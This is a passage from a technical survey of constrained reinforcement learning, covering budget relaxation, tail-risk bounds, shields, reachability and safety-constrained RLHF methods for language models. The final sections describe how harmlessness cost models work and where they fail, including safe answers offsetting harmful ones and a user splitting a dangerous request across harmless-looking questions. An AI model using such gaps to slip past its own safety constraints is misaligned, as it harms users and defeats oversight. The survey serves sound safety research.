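> u = λ / β

as *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) also derives.

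With the two dosing rules from earlier, λ is 2. If β is 4, the budget rises from 4% to 4.5%, and time in range rises from 76% to 77%. For a patient whose λ is 6, the budget would rise to 5.5%.

The second patient gets a looser budget because lows are harder to avoid, not because they are less dangerous. Hounie and colleagues call it natural to relax constraints more when they are harder to satisfy. This seems sensible in their experiments, where the constraints concerned how a classifier handles rotated images and how evenly it serves different users. It is hard to justify for a limit that protects someone from injury.

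The quadratic cost also loosens budgets that the agent could have met. Because this cost is close to zero for small relaxations, any binding constraint loosens a little. In the example, the 4% budget becomes 4.5% even though a mixture of the two rules meets 4% exactly. A linear cost, h(u) = γu, avoids this by keeping the budget at d as long as λ is below γ. If meeting d would require a λ above γ, the budget loosens and training becomes equivalent to using a fixed penalty of γ, as Hounie and colleagues point out. A designer who wants relaxation only as a last resort could therefore set γ very high.

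In Ding and colleagues' monitoring task, the relaxed version had the robot divide its time among all three areas and loosened one minimum more than the other. The researchers prove that their algorithms approach the best combination of policy and relaxation. For one algorithm, this holds for the latest policy, not only for the average over training. The tests are small, and they leave large neural networks and learning from samples to future work.

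The designer still has to choose β or γ, which have the same drawbacks as a penalty weight. For example, doubling the reward for time in range would raise the first patient's budget to 5%, even if nobody had changed their view of low glucose.

### Estimating an unknown threshold

Sometimes a correct threshold exists but the agent does not know it. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) gives the examples of a car entering a country with different traffic laws and a clinical trial of a new drug. Its algorithm, SPOT, estimates the threshold while it learns the task. At every step, the agent observes its reward, its progress on the constraint and a noisy sample of the threshold. SPOT averages the recent samples and calculates a margin of error around the average.

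The designer then chooses which end of the margin to use. The *pessimistic* version trains against the strictest plausible threshold, which reduces both violations and reward. The *optimistic* version uses the most lenient plausible threshold, which increases both. Zuo and He also allow a blend of the two.

They prove that, over T episodes, total violation and total shortfall in reward grow roughly in proportion to √T, so the average per episode falls about tenfold between 100 episodes and 10,000. The proof requires a finite number of states and actions, and a policy that meets the chosen estimate with room to spare. The margins can also be extremely wide. For a day of 288 steps with a thousand states, ten actions and 95% confidence, their formula gives a margin larger than one step until the agent has tried the same action in the same state at the same time of day more than eleven million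 times.

SPOT's most demanding assumption is that the environment supplies samples of the threshold. A car's camera can read speed signs, and each reading is a noisy sample of a number that a traffic authority has chosen. A glucose sensor measures glucose, but its readings can't reveal the panel's judgement that 4% of the day is acceptable. SPOT can therefore recover a decision about risk only if other people have already made it and posted it somewhere.

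### One policy for a range of budgets

A designer can also postpone the choice by training a policy that takes the budget as an input. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) starts with a network trained on recorded episodes. Its inputs include a target return and a target cost, and it learns which actions were typical of episodes that ended with those totals. During use, a program subtracts each step's reward and cost from the targets, so the inputs always show how much of each remains. The operator can change the budget by entering a different target cost, without retraining the network.

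Unfortunately, the agent's actual cost often differs from the target. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues found policies that overspent, policies that were far too cautious, and policies that did both at different targets. Their method, PLS, therefore treats the two targets as dials and learns what each setting really does:

1. The operator starts with a pair of targets already known to be safe.
2. The agent runs with those targets, and the program measures its actual return and cost.
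3. A statistical model called a *Gaussian process* predicts the return and cost of nearby settings, with a margin of error for each prediction.
4. The program tries a new setting only if the upper end of its predicted cost is within budget.
5. Once it has explored the safe settings, the program looks for the one with the highest return.

If the model's assumptions hold, every setting tried meets the budget on average, with a probability the designer chooses. The main assumptions are that actions have nearly predictable results, that the recorded episodes include some with totals close to the targets, and that cost changes smoothly as the targets change. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues consider the safe starting point easy to find, since the operator can enter very low targets. But an operator should verify that starting point before relying on it, because actual costs can stray far from targets.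 The researchers also acknowledge that a few unsafe runs may occur in practice because the model is not always accurate.

Of seven methods tested on nine simulated robot tasks with a budget of 20, only PLS stayed within budget on all nine. The same network without the dial-tuning step, with its target cost set to 20, exceeded the budget on two tasks. In one of these, a four-legged robot runs in a circle, and the cost was 2.2 times the budget. PLS reduced this to 0.77 times the budget, but normalised reward also fell, from 0.47 to 0.41. CCAC, which also accepts a range of budgets, exceeded the budget on five tasks.

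With a policy like this, the user can set the level of risk. A doctor could compare the time in range at each setting, then enter 4% for one patient and 1% for a frailer one. A hospital under pressure to improve its time-in-range figures could also enter 6% without retraining the policy or consulting an engineer.

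## Bounds on episodes, steps and worst cases

Suppose a policy has no cost in 95% of episodes and a cost of 500 in the other 5%. Its average cost is 0.05 × 500 = 25, which equals the usual Safety Gym budget, even though the robot spends half of its 1,000 steps in contact with hazards in one episode out of twenty. An average over patients, or over prompts to a language model, can hide the same pattern. Other bounds rule this policy out, but they are harder to train for. On some tasks, agents trained to meet them barely did the task and still breached the bound.

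### Eight bounds on one policy

Wachi and colleagues define seven kinds of bound. The table applies these and an eighth, conditional value at risk, to the policy above. C is the total undiscounted cost of an episode, c_t is the cost of step t, and N is the number of steps in an unsafe state. Each such step costs 1, so C and N are equal here.

| Bound | Requirement | Result for this policy |
|---|---|---|
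| Expected cost | E[C] ≤ d | 25, meets a budget of 25 |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | E[N] ≤ d | 25, meets a budget of 25 |
| Joint chance constraint | P(N ≥ 1) ≤ ε | 5%, meets ε = 0.05 but not 0.01 |
| Expected cost at each step | E[c_t] ≤ m_t for every t | 0.025 if breaches are spread evenly |
| Conditional value at risk | average C of the worst 10% ≤ d | 250, ten times over |
| Almost-sure total cost | P(C ≤ d) = 1 | fails in 5% of episodes |
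| Almost-sure step cost, fixed maximum | P(c_t ≤ m) = 1 for every t | fails for any m below 1 |
| Almost-sure step cost, varying maximum | P(c_t ≤ m_t) = 1 for every t | fails if m_t is below 1 when a breach can happen |

*Almost surely* means with probability one. The joint chance constraint covers all the steps of an episode together but doesn't account for how long a breach lasts. A policy that touches a hazard for a single step in every episode has a violation probability of 100%, twenty times that of the policy that sometimes stays in contact for 500 steps.

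The expected cost at each step is an average over episodes, even though its limit applies at every step. Only the last two rows are step-wise constraints in the full sense. They also simplify the cost function, because the designer can use the measured quantity as the cost and the limit as the maximum. For example, the designer can require that a motor's torque never exceed 3 newton-metres, without using an indicator or a budget. A varying maximum can match the speed limits along a road.

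*Value at risk* at level α is the smallest cost that at most a fraction α of episodes exceed. For this policy it is 0 at α = 0.1, since only 5% of episodes have a nonzero cost. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes. In the worst tenth here, half the episodes have a cost of 500 and half have a cost of 0, so CVaR is 250. Some papers define CVaR as the average of all costs at or above the value at risk. That gives the same result for smooth distributions, but here it would give 25, because every episode has a cost of at least 0.

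### Which bounds imply which

For the same budget, an almost-sure bound on an episode's total cost implies the CVaR bound, which implies the expected-cost bound. This holds because the worst episode costs at least as much as the average of the worst fraction α of episodes, which is at least the average of all episodes. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α approaches 0, it approaches the cost of the worst episode.

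An average budget limits how often bad episodes can occur. If a share p of episodes cost at least 500, they alone add at least 500p to the average. With an average of 25, p can be at most 25/500, or 5%. The opening policy therefore has the largest share of episodes at that cost that the budget allows.

A bound on expected visits also bounds the probability of any visit. In an episode with at least one visit, N is 1 or more. In every other episode, N is 0. So the indicator of "at least one visit" is never larger than N:

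> 1(N ≥ 1) ≤ N
>
> and, averaging both sides over episodes,
>
> P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N]

Wachi and colleagues reach the same inequality by adding up the probability of a visit at each step. An engineer who wants at most a 1% chance of any unsafe step can therefore set a budget of 0.01 expected visits per episode and use an ordinary expected-cost algorithm. This budget is stricter than necessary, because it also excludes some policies that would meet the 1% target. A policy that enters an unsafe state in one episode out of 1,000 and stays for 500 steps averages 0.5 visits per episode, fifty times the budget, although its chance of a visit is 0.1%. If the episode ends at the first breach, as it does for the power cuts in *RL2Grid*, there is at most one visit, so the expected number of visits equals the probability of a visit.

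A budget for the whole episode can also be rewritten as a series of limits on single steps. Let η be the budget that remains:

> η_0 = d
>
> η_{t+1} = (η_t − c_t) / γ

The total stays within d if and only if each step's cost is no more than the η remaining at that step. This requires costs that are never negative, since a later negative cost could otherwise bring an excessive total back within d. Wachi and colleagues use this result to show that a step-wise constraint with a varying maximum can express both of the other almost-sure bounds. The maximum depends on earlier steps in the episode, so the designer cannot set its values in advance.

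According to the survey, almost-sure bounds usually lower the reward. An example from Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, shows how much. An episode has two steps, each move earns 1 and costs 1, and the budget is 1.95. An agent that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has an average cost of 1.8, but it moves twice, at a cost of 2, in 81% of episodes. Yang, Simão and colleagues consider this hardly acceptable when safety is critical. An almost-sure bound would allow only one move per episode, so preventing an excess of 0.05 would reduce the return from 1.8 to 1. That loss is worth accepting if any excess would burn out a motor, but not if the budget was only a rough figure.

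### The worst episodes of standard algorithms

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, checked how often trained agents resemble the opening policy. They ran the final policies of five standard algorithms for 100 episodes each on three Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, with a budget of 25. In every combination of algorithm and task, the worst tenth of episodes exceeded the budget by a factor of 4.4 to 18.2.

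Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average, so the tails are less surprising. Tetteh and Fleming trained for one million steps, while Spoor and colleagues trained for 35 million and got average costs close to 25 on one of the same tasks. Longer training might shrink the tails as well.

A low average cost did not rule out episodes with very high costs. On PointGoal1, CPO's cost averaged 19 over all episodes but 139 over the worst tenth. On PointPush1, where a robot pushes a box to a goal, one of the researchers' own algorithms averaged 20 overall and 204 over the worst tenth. A tenth of 204 is about 20, so nearly all of that algorithm's cost came from one episode in ten.

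### Carrying the remaining budget in the state

An insulin controller that sees only the present situation cannot know whether the patient has already had nine low readings today or none. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining share of the budget, z, to the state. It starts at 1 and changes at every step:

> z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t / d) / γ

With no discounting, z is the fraction of the budget left, so nine low readings out of a budget of 11 leave z at 2/11. The agent gets its ordinary reward while z is zero or more, but once z is negative, a fixed penalty replaces the reward at every remaining step. A wrapper around the environment tracks z and applies the penalty, so any standard algorithm can train the agent without a multiplier. Sootla and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the best achievable value approaches that of the problem in which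 the constraint must hold almost surely as the penalty grows.

Their tests include a double pendulum in which only the starting position is random. TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier and CPO still produced widely varying costs. They met the limit on average cost by prioritizing the task from some starting positions and safety from others. TRPO with the remaining budget included in its state performed best overall.

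On a simpler pendulum task, three algorithms with this wrapper stayed within budget in every test episode. Each policy was tested for 100 episodes, so its true failure rate could still be about 3%. In Safety Gym, where the state has dozens of dimensions, a few episodes went over budget. Most episodes had returns as high as those of TRPO with a multiplier, but in a few the agent gave up much of the task to stay safe, which lowered the average return.

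Sootla and colleagues also removed the parts of the method one at a time. Without z in the state, the double-pendulum agent left much of its budget unused and did worse at the task, because it had to act as if the budget might already be nearly gone. Raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget, but some went over again at values of 10,000 and above, which they attribute to numerical problems. The designer therefore has to tune the penalty instead of a multiplier, though results did not vary much across the range.

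The fixed penalty has a worse flaw for many safety rules. Since costs can only lower z, an agent that has exceeded its budget gets the same penalty at every later step, whatever it does. After the patient's twelfth low reading, for example, a thirteenth does not increase the penalty. The method also does not keep the agent within budget during training, and each extra constraint adds another number to the state.

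Because the budget is the starting value of z, one policy can learn to handle different budgets. Sootla and colleagues trained policies with starting budgets drawn at random from 5 to 100, and the resulting policies worked at several budgets without retraining.

### Training on the tail

WCSAC keeps the Lagrange multiplier but applies it to CVaR instead of the average. An ordinary cost value function predicts only the average future cost. Yang, Simão and colleagues train a second network to predict its variance and assume that costs follow a bell curve. CVaR then has a simple formula:

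> CVaR_α = mean + k_α × standard deviation

where k_α is 1.75 for the worst 10% and 2.06 for the worst 5%. The multiplier rises when this estimate is over budget. Of two policies with the same average, the one with more variable costs therefore gets the larger penalty.

The bell curve fits the opening policy badly. With a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 109, the formula gives 216 for the worst 10%, where the true value is 250, and 250 for the worst 5%, where the true value is 500. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a later version of the work, Yang, Simão and colleagues acknowledge that the bell curve may underestimate cost. They add a variant that learns the distribution's shape by predicting its quantiles, and it behaves more cautiously.

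A better shape does not help if the network's predictions are wrong. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that WCSAC adjusts its multiplier using the network's estimate of risk. If that estimate is too low early in training, the penalty stays too weak. An alternative is to adjust the multiplier using the measured costs of the worst recent episodes.

Tetteh and Fleming tried this on PointGoal1, along with three other ways to tighten the constraint: carrying the budget in the state, predicting which states are still recoverable, and using a network to predict 32 quantiles of future cost. Each of their 38 training runs used a single seed. With every method, more pressure on cost drove the return towards zero, while the worst tenth of episodes still had a cost of about 130 or more.

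Results were much better with running robots. The paper's own algorithm, OQ-SAC, combines predicted quantiles with extra exploration and a fixed weight on cost. For three of four robots, it kept the cost of the worst tenth of episodes within 25 on every seed. On HalfCheetah it never broke the speed limit, and its return of 2,868 was less than a tenth below the 3,146 achieved by PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, which had an average cost of 548. In tests with one seed, an ordinary Lagrangian method also controlled the tail when just trained with a lower cost budget.

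Tetteh and Fleming think the difference depends on whether the agent can reliably complete episodes that are both safe and productive. On HalfCheetah, every episode they examined was both. On the navigation task PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were safe and had a high return. They also varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, using one seed. The worst tenth of episodes had an average cost of 41 with one hazard and 397 with sixteen, so even the easiest layout exceeded the budget. They concede that all the successes were on running tasks and all the failures were on navigation tasks, so another difference between the two groups could be responsible.

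### A multiplier for every state

A single multiplier gives cost the same weight in every state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes a robot too cautious in safe places and not cautious enough near hazards. If the constraint must hold from every state, each state needs its own multiplier, λ(s). Because there are infinitely many states, a neural network has to supply these multipliers.

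Earlier multiplier networks oscillated badly, for two reasons beyond the usual lag in λ. A network generalises, so raising λ next to an obstacle also raises it on the safe floor nearby. Once the policy learns to avoid an obstacle, the training data no longer includes it, so the network can lose the high λ it had learned there.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues add a penalty on the square of the breach, as other augmented Lagrangian methods do. They also stop pushing the network's weights directly up or down. Instead, they calculate what λ should be in each sampled state and train the network to match:

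> target for λ(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρ F(s))

F(s) is the expected discounted number of breaches from state s onwards, and ρ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 2, ρ = 5 and F = 0.4, the target is 4.

Since F cannot be negative, this target can never be lower than the current λ, which is the same problem that a zero budget causes for a single multiplier. In their experiments, Zhang, Yang and colleagues relax the constraint from F(s) = 0 to F(s) ≤ 0.1 to prevent excessive caution, and λ can then fall. At their discount factor of 0.99, this tolerance permits a 10% chance of one immediate breach, or a certain breach about 230 steps ahead, so the agents they tested did not have to satisfy a strict step-wise constraint.

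Across eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds each, the method had the best overall combination of return and cost, and its training curves were much steadier than those of an earlier multiplier network. The learned multiplier λ rises around an obstacle when the robot moves faster, which makes physical sense because the robot then needs more room to brake. The published comparison uses average episode costs, so it doesn't show how bad the worst episodes were. The convergence proof assumes that cost is a convex function of the policy and that the networks are exact, neither of which is true in practice.

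### Ending episodes after a breach

The method that Roux and colleagues used to train the two-legged robot Bolt comes from Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, who developed it for Solo-12, a light four-legged robot. Ending an episode at the first breach is an old idea, but a beginner breaches something at almost every step and so never learns to walk. CaT, short for "constraints as terminations", ends the rewards with a probability that depends on the size of the breach:

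> δ = max over i of [ p_i × min(1, breach_i / largest recent breach_i) ]

Here i runs over the constraints, and p_i is the highest probability the designer allows for constraint i. The simulated robot keeps going, and the program multiplies the reward for this step and all later steps by 1 − δ, which has the same effect on average as stopping the robot.

If a motor exceeds its limit of 3 newton-metres by 0.5, the largest recent breach was 1, and p is 0.25, then δ is 0.125 and the robot keeps 87.5% of its future reward. Ten such steps in a row would leave it with 26%. As the robot improves, the largest recent breach shrinks, so small breaches still have a noticeable effect. This avoids the fading signal that Pan and colleagues saw in their voltage network.

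Chane-Sane and colleagues set p to 1 for knee and body collisions and for hard foot impacts. For torque, joint speed and most other constraints, p rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. They compared four methods in simulation on flat ground, with four seeds each. N-P3O is their reproduction of an earlier method that adds penalties for exceeding a budget.

| Method | Total reward | Time with a motor over its torque limit |
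|---|---|---|
| End the rewards at any breach | 0 | not applicable |
| CaT with p = 1 for every constraint | 0 | not applicable |
| N-P3O | 593 | 8% |
| CaT | 683 | 0.5% |

The two strictest versions learned nothing. With more than 60 constraint terms, an untrained robot always violates at least one, so it loses its rewards before it can learn which actions earn them. The gentler version of CaT did better than N-P3O on both measures. However, Chane-Sane and colleagues built the N-P3O baseline themselves and had to change some of its constraints into rewards to make it converge. This makes the size of CaT's advantage less certain than the fact that it did better.

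The real robot, trained with CaT, was then tested on stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body. It succeeded in 79% of attempts, with a motor over its torque limit 0.5% of the time. When following the speed command was also a constraint, success rose to 91% and time over the torque limit to 1.7%. Enforcing the walking-style rules on every surface, not just flat ground, reduced success to 34%, because a robot that must keep its body level can't climb onto a platform.

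CaT has no budget, so the designer chooses p, trains the robot and only then finds out that the breach rate is 0.5%, much as with a penalty weight. Ending the rewards also has a limited effect on rare disasters, because an episode can lose no more than its own return. If the opening policy lost everything in its 5% of bad episodes, it would still keep 95% of its return, and training would favor it over a safe policy that earned 10% less.

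### Correcting actions before the agent takes them

All the methods so far change what the agent learns. A shield instead checks each action before the agent takes it. Kwon and colleagues added a shield to their insulin controllers. A *safety layer* is a shield that replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. It can work from the start of training, when the policy is still bad.

One way to decide which actions are safe is a *control barrier function*, a function h that is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The layer accepts an action only if

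> h(next state) ≥ (1 − κ) × h(current state)

for some κ between 0 and 1. If h starts at zero or more, it can never become negative. Let h be a robot's distance from a wall in metres, and let κ be 0.2. From 10 metres away, the robot may move at most 2 metres closer in the next step, then 1.6 metres, then 1.28. If the policy asks for 3 metres in the first step, the layer gives it 2.

This guarantee requires an accurate prediction of the next state and a suitable h. Distance works as h for a robot that can stop at once. Glucose minus 70 would not work for an insulin pump, because the pump cannot undo earlier doses when glucose gets close to 70, so h would have to include the insulin still active. Ganai and colleagues note that there is no systematic way to find barrier functions for complicated systems, and that the ones people do find tend to be overcautious.

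*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) describes another drawback. If the policy doesn't account for the shield, it may keep proposing actions that would cross the boundary, and the shield's corrections make the motion jerky. Different proposed actions can also lead to the same corrected action, which makes it harder for the agent to learn which proposal was better.

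### Learning which states are still recoverable

A car five metres from a wall at 90 km/h has not yet breached a safety limit, but it will. *Reachability* methods therefore distinguish states that are safe now from states in which the agent can remain safe. When the policy and environment are deterministic, a simple measure is the largest breach that will occur under the policy from the present state onwards. If it is zero, the policy never breaches the limit from that state.

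This measure is a weak guide for learning. If the agent shortens a long breach without lowering its peak, the measure does not change. It also makes little sense when outcomes are random. Ganai and colleagues replace it with the probability φ of ever reaching an unsafe state, which follows a simple rule:

> φ(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, otherwise the average of φ over the possible next states

Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a low reading in the next five minutes, and otherwise reaches a state where the later risk is 5%. Then φ is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145. A network can learn φ from experience the same way it learns future reward, without a model of the patient.

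Rao and colleagues build reachability into the value of each action. One network estimates the smallest margin to the limit that the robot will have from now on, and a second network learns a joint value, which is roughly

> joint value = the smaller of (expected return, K × smallest future margin)

If the policy is heading for a breach, the margin is negative and no amount of reward can offset it, whereas with a Lagrange multiplier a large enough reward always can. The constant K scales the margin so that the margin does not limit the value of safe actions. Rao and colleagues prove that if the problem has finitely many states, K is large enough, and training starts close enough to a safe solution, then training converges to the best policy that never leaves the safe region.

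They tested a neural-network version on eleven simulated balancing and running tasks while an adversary pushed the robot towards failure. The table gives the return on three of these tasks, with the average cost per episode in brackets.

| Task | Joint value | Shield | PPO with multiplier | SAC with multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 (0.03) | 1,170 (0.00) | 1,074 (0.97) | 755 (0.40) |
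| Walker2d | 2,870 (0.00) | 973 (0.00) | 3,963 (0.25) | 701 (0.27) |
| Ant with a speed limit | 941 (0.00) | 674 (0.05) | 113 (0.89) | 1,252 (0.12) |

The joint method's highest average cost on any task was 0.03, or about three breaches in 100 episodes. The shield was nearly as safe, but it had a lower return on ten of the eleven tasks. On Walker2d, PPO with a multiplier had a 38% higher return than the joint method but averaged one breach every four episodes.

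The comparison is a little unfair to the multipliers, which work badly with the zero budget used here. A few breaches remain because the proof does not cover neural networks. In practice, Rao and colleagues set K as high as they can before training becomes unstable. The method needs a continuous measure of the distance to the limit and full knowledge of the state. An insulin controller has the distance but not the full state. None of the eleven tasks involves finding a way between hazards, a kind of task in which Tetteh and Fleming could not get a single policy's worst episodes within budget.

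## Harmlessness limits for language models

No instrument measures how harmful a chatbot's answer is, whereas an insulin controller can measure how far a patient's blood glucose is from 70 mg/dL. Developers who want to limit harm therefore train a second network to score answers, and use its score as the cost. This method has removed most of the harmful answers from small research models. But a limit on the score means little unless you know how the scoring network behaves.

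The usual way to train a chatbot is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which one they prefer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model until its answers score well. If people give only one overall preference for each pair, it has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. For example, a chatbot that refuses every request is harmless but doesn't help its users.

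### Safe RLHF, step by step

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two. One of their examples is a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed answer is more helpful, in the narrow sense of doing what the user asked, and a refusal is less harmful. Someone who must choose a single winner has to decide which quality matters more, and different people will decide differently. The method avoids this choice at the labelling stage:

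1. Crowdworkers mark each answer as safe or harmful. An answer is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, which include violence, privacy violations, self-harm and controversial political topics.
2. They rank the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
3. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safe/harmful labels together train a *cost model*.
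4. Reinforcement learning with a Lagrange multiplier adjusts the language model to raise the average reward while keeping the average cost within a budget.

An episode here is a single answer. Each word or word fragment is a step, but both models give their scores only at the last step. A further penalty keeps the language model close to the version it started from.

The cost model needs both kinds of label. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, it learns from the rankings that

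> P(A ranks as more harmful than B) = σ(C(A) − C(B))

where C is the cost and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to every cost would fit the rankings just as well. A budget of 0 would then mean nothing. The safe/harmful labels remove this freedom by adding a second requirement:

> P(A has the label "harmful") = σ(C(A))

Dai and colleagues interpret a harmful or safe label as a comparison with an imaginary answer on the border between the two, which has a cost of 0. The predicted chance of a harmful label is 50% at a cost of 0, about 95% at 3, and about 5% at −3.

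"Safe RLHF" first states the constraint as a limit on the cost of every answer to every prompt, C ≤ 0. Because standard reinforcement learning methods can't easily guarantee that, it limits the average cost instead. This limit was 0 in the first of three rounds of training and −3 in the other two.

Their multiplier update differs slightly from the usual one:

> ln λ ← ln λ + α λ (average cost − budget)

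The average cost is a moving average over recent answers. With λ = 1, α = 0.01 and an average cost 5 over budget, λ rises to about 1.05. If λ started at 10, the same excess would raise it to about 16.5. Because the update is applied to the logarithm of λ, λ can get very small but never reaches zero.

### What the first experiments found

The starting point was Alpaca-7B, a small model even in 2023, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. On an evaluation set of mostly risky prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of its answers harmful, compared with 2.45% after three rounds. Elo ratings, calculated from human judges' head-to-head comparisons, imply that the final model would beat Alpaca about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

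The constraint was not the only cause, because from the second round on, researchers also attacked the model with new prompts and added the successful ones to the training data. Comparing the multiplier with fixed weights on cost is a fairer test. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the multiplier. This agrees with the earlier grid searches for penalty weights, though seven values are again a coarse grid.

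Separating the labels improved agreement only modestly. Crowdworkers agreed 66.53% of the time on safety and 69.00% on helpfulness, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. Even with written guidelines and a narrower question, they often disagreed about which of two answers was safer.

The method also scores each answer separately, so a user who spreads a dangerous request over ten innocent-looking questions may never receive an answer with a high cost. Dai and colleagues list longer conversations as future work.

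### Safety compensation

Safe answers have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones when costs are averaged. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this *safety compensation*. In its example, a model answers two prompts, one at a cost of −10 and the other at 5. The average cost is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0 even though the second answer is harmful.

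A glucose cost that could go negative would have the same flaw. Tightening the budget does not solve the problem, because another answer can still offset the harmful one. At a budget of −3, that other answer must have a cost of −11 instead of −5.

Their remedy is the one that works for glucose, which is to stop the cost at zero:

> rectified cost = max(0, C)

In the example, the rectified costs are 0 and 5. Their average is 2.5, and it can fall to 0 only if the second answer becomes safe. Setting a budget of 0 on the average rectified cost is therefore the same as the original requirement that every answer be safe.

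The training method, RePO, sorts each batch of answers into safe and harmful ones. It trains on the safe answers for helpfulness alone. For the harmful ones, it combines reward and cost, weighting cost by λ. As in other cases where the budget is zero, λ can never fall. Peng and colleagues accept this and call λ a penalty instead of a Lagrange multiplier. They cap it at 15 for one model and 80 for the other.

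The experiment demonstrating compensation used prompts on which Alpaca-7B already had an average cost below 0, although nearly half of its answers were harmful. Because the average constraint was already met, it did not push training to change those answers, and Safe RLHF made little progress on them. Near the end of training, about a third of the answers in each batch of 128 were still harmful under Safe RLHF, compared with only a few under RePO.

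The table gives their main results. SACPO is a method that learns directly from ranked answers, without a reinforcement learning stage.

| Model and training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, before | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
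| Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

With Safe RLHF, the Llama model's average cost is almost 7 below the budget, yet nearly a quarter of its answers have a positive cost. RePO reduces that share to 8.5%, but the constraint is supposed to hold for every answer. The reward model rated RePO's answers slightly more helpful than those of the starting models, and Safe RLHF's slightly less helpful.

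The cost model in the third column also guided the training, so it may make all three methods look safer than they are. GPT-4o gave lower rates, but mostly on different and often more hostile prompts, so scoring error doesn't explain the whole gap between the columns. On Llama, Peng and colleagues trained RePO with a learning rate 2.5 times that of Safe RLHF, which could account for some of the difference between the two methods, although they regard the comparison as a test of the rectified cost alone.

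### A fixed penalty and a different cost model

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep the average but drop the moving multiplier. They maximise

> average reward − λ × max(0, average cost − budget)

with a fixed λ. The rectification applies to the average, not to each answer, so safe answers can still pay for harmful ones. Pandit and colleagues state that their method enforces safety in expectation and not for each sample. They argue that a bound on every answer would make training brittle.

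The "certifiable" part is a theorem. If no reward is larger than R_max, the best policy for this objective exceeds the budget by at most ε whenever

> λ ≥ R_max / ε

The proof also assumes the best permitted policy has an average reward of at least 0. Without that assumption, λ might have to be twice as large. If rewards go up to 10 and the designer wants to be within 0.01 of the budget, λ has to be 1,000. Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate value by experiment. A λ of 30 put all test answers on the safe side of the line but made many of them much less helpful. The guarantee therefore requires a much harsher penalty than anyone would want to use, and it holds only for a perfectly optimised policy.

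Their cost model is also different. It learns only from safe/harmful labels, without rankings, and outputs a probability of harm between 0 and 1. They don't emphasise one advantage of this, which is that limiting the average score also limits how many answers can have high scores. If the average is at most 0.1, at most 20% of answers can score 0.5 or more, because those answers alone would bring the average to 0.1 even if all the others scored 0. An unbounded cost doesn't set such a limit, since one extremely safe answer can offset any number of harmful ones.

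They tested the two changes separately, with people judging the answers to prompts from their own collection:

| Cost model | Training | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Moving multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Moving multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Replacing the cost model helped more than replacing the multiplier, and doing both helped far more than expected from the separate gains. The new cost model was trained on data from the same collection as the test prompts, which probably gave it an advantage. In a larger comparison on 1,172 prompts, people judged the new method's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's 677 times and more harmful 455 times.

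### Comparing whole distributions

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare all of a model's costs with those of the model it started from. They sort both sets from lowest to highest. If the new model's cost is no higher at any rank, its distribution is safer in a strong sense called *first-order stochastic dominance*. Suppose four answers from the old model have costs of −8, −2, 4 and 10, and four from the new one have costs of −12, −8, −1 and 3. The new model's costs are lower at every rank, by 4, 6, 5 and 7.

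Few pairs of models would pass such a strict test, so the method, called RAD, uses a softer constraint. It averages the improvements over all ranks, counting ranks where the new model is worse as zero, and requires the average to be at least 10. A model whose costs were 12 lower in the best 90% of answers and 50 higher in the worst 10% would meet the constraint, with an average improvement of 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires the ranks where the new model is worse to disappear, and report that they usually do as training goes on.

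Weighting the ranks offers more protection. If all the weight is on the worst answers, the constraint requires an improvement in conditional value at risk, and improvements to other answers don't count. A small Qwen model trained this way gave safe answers to 97% of test prompts, according to the cost model, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the starting model. Its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's, but its worst answers had lower costs.

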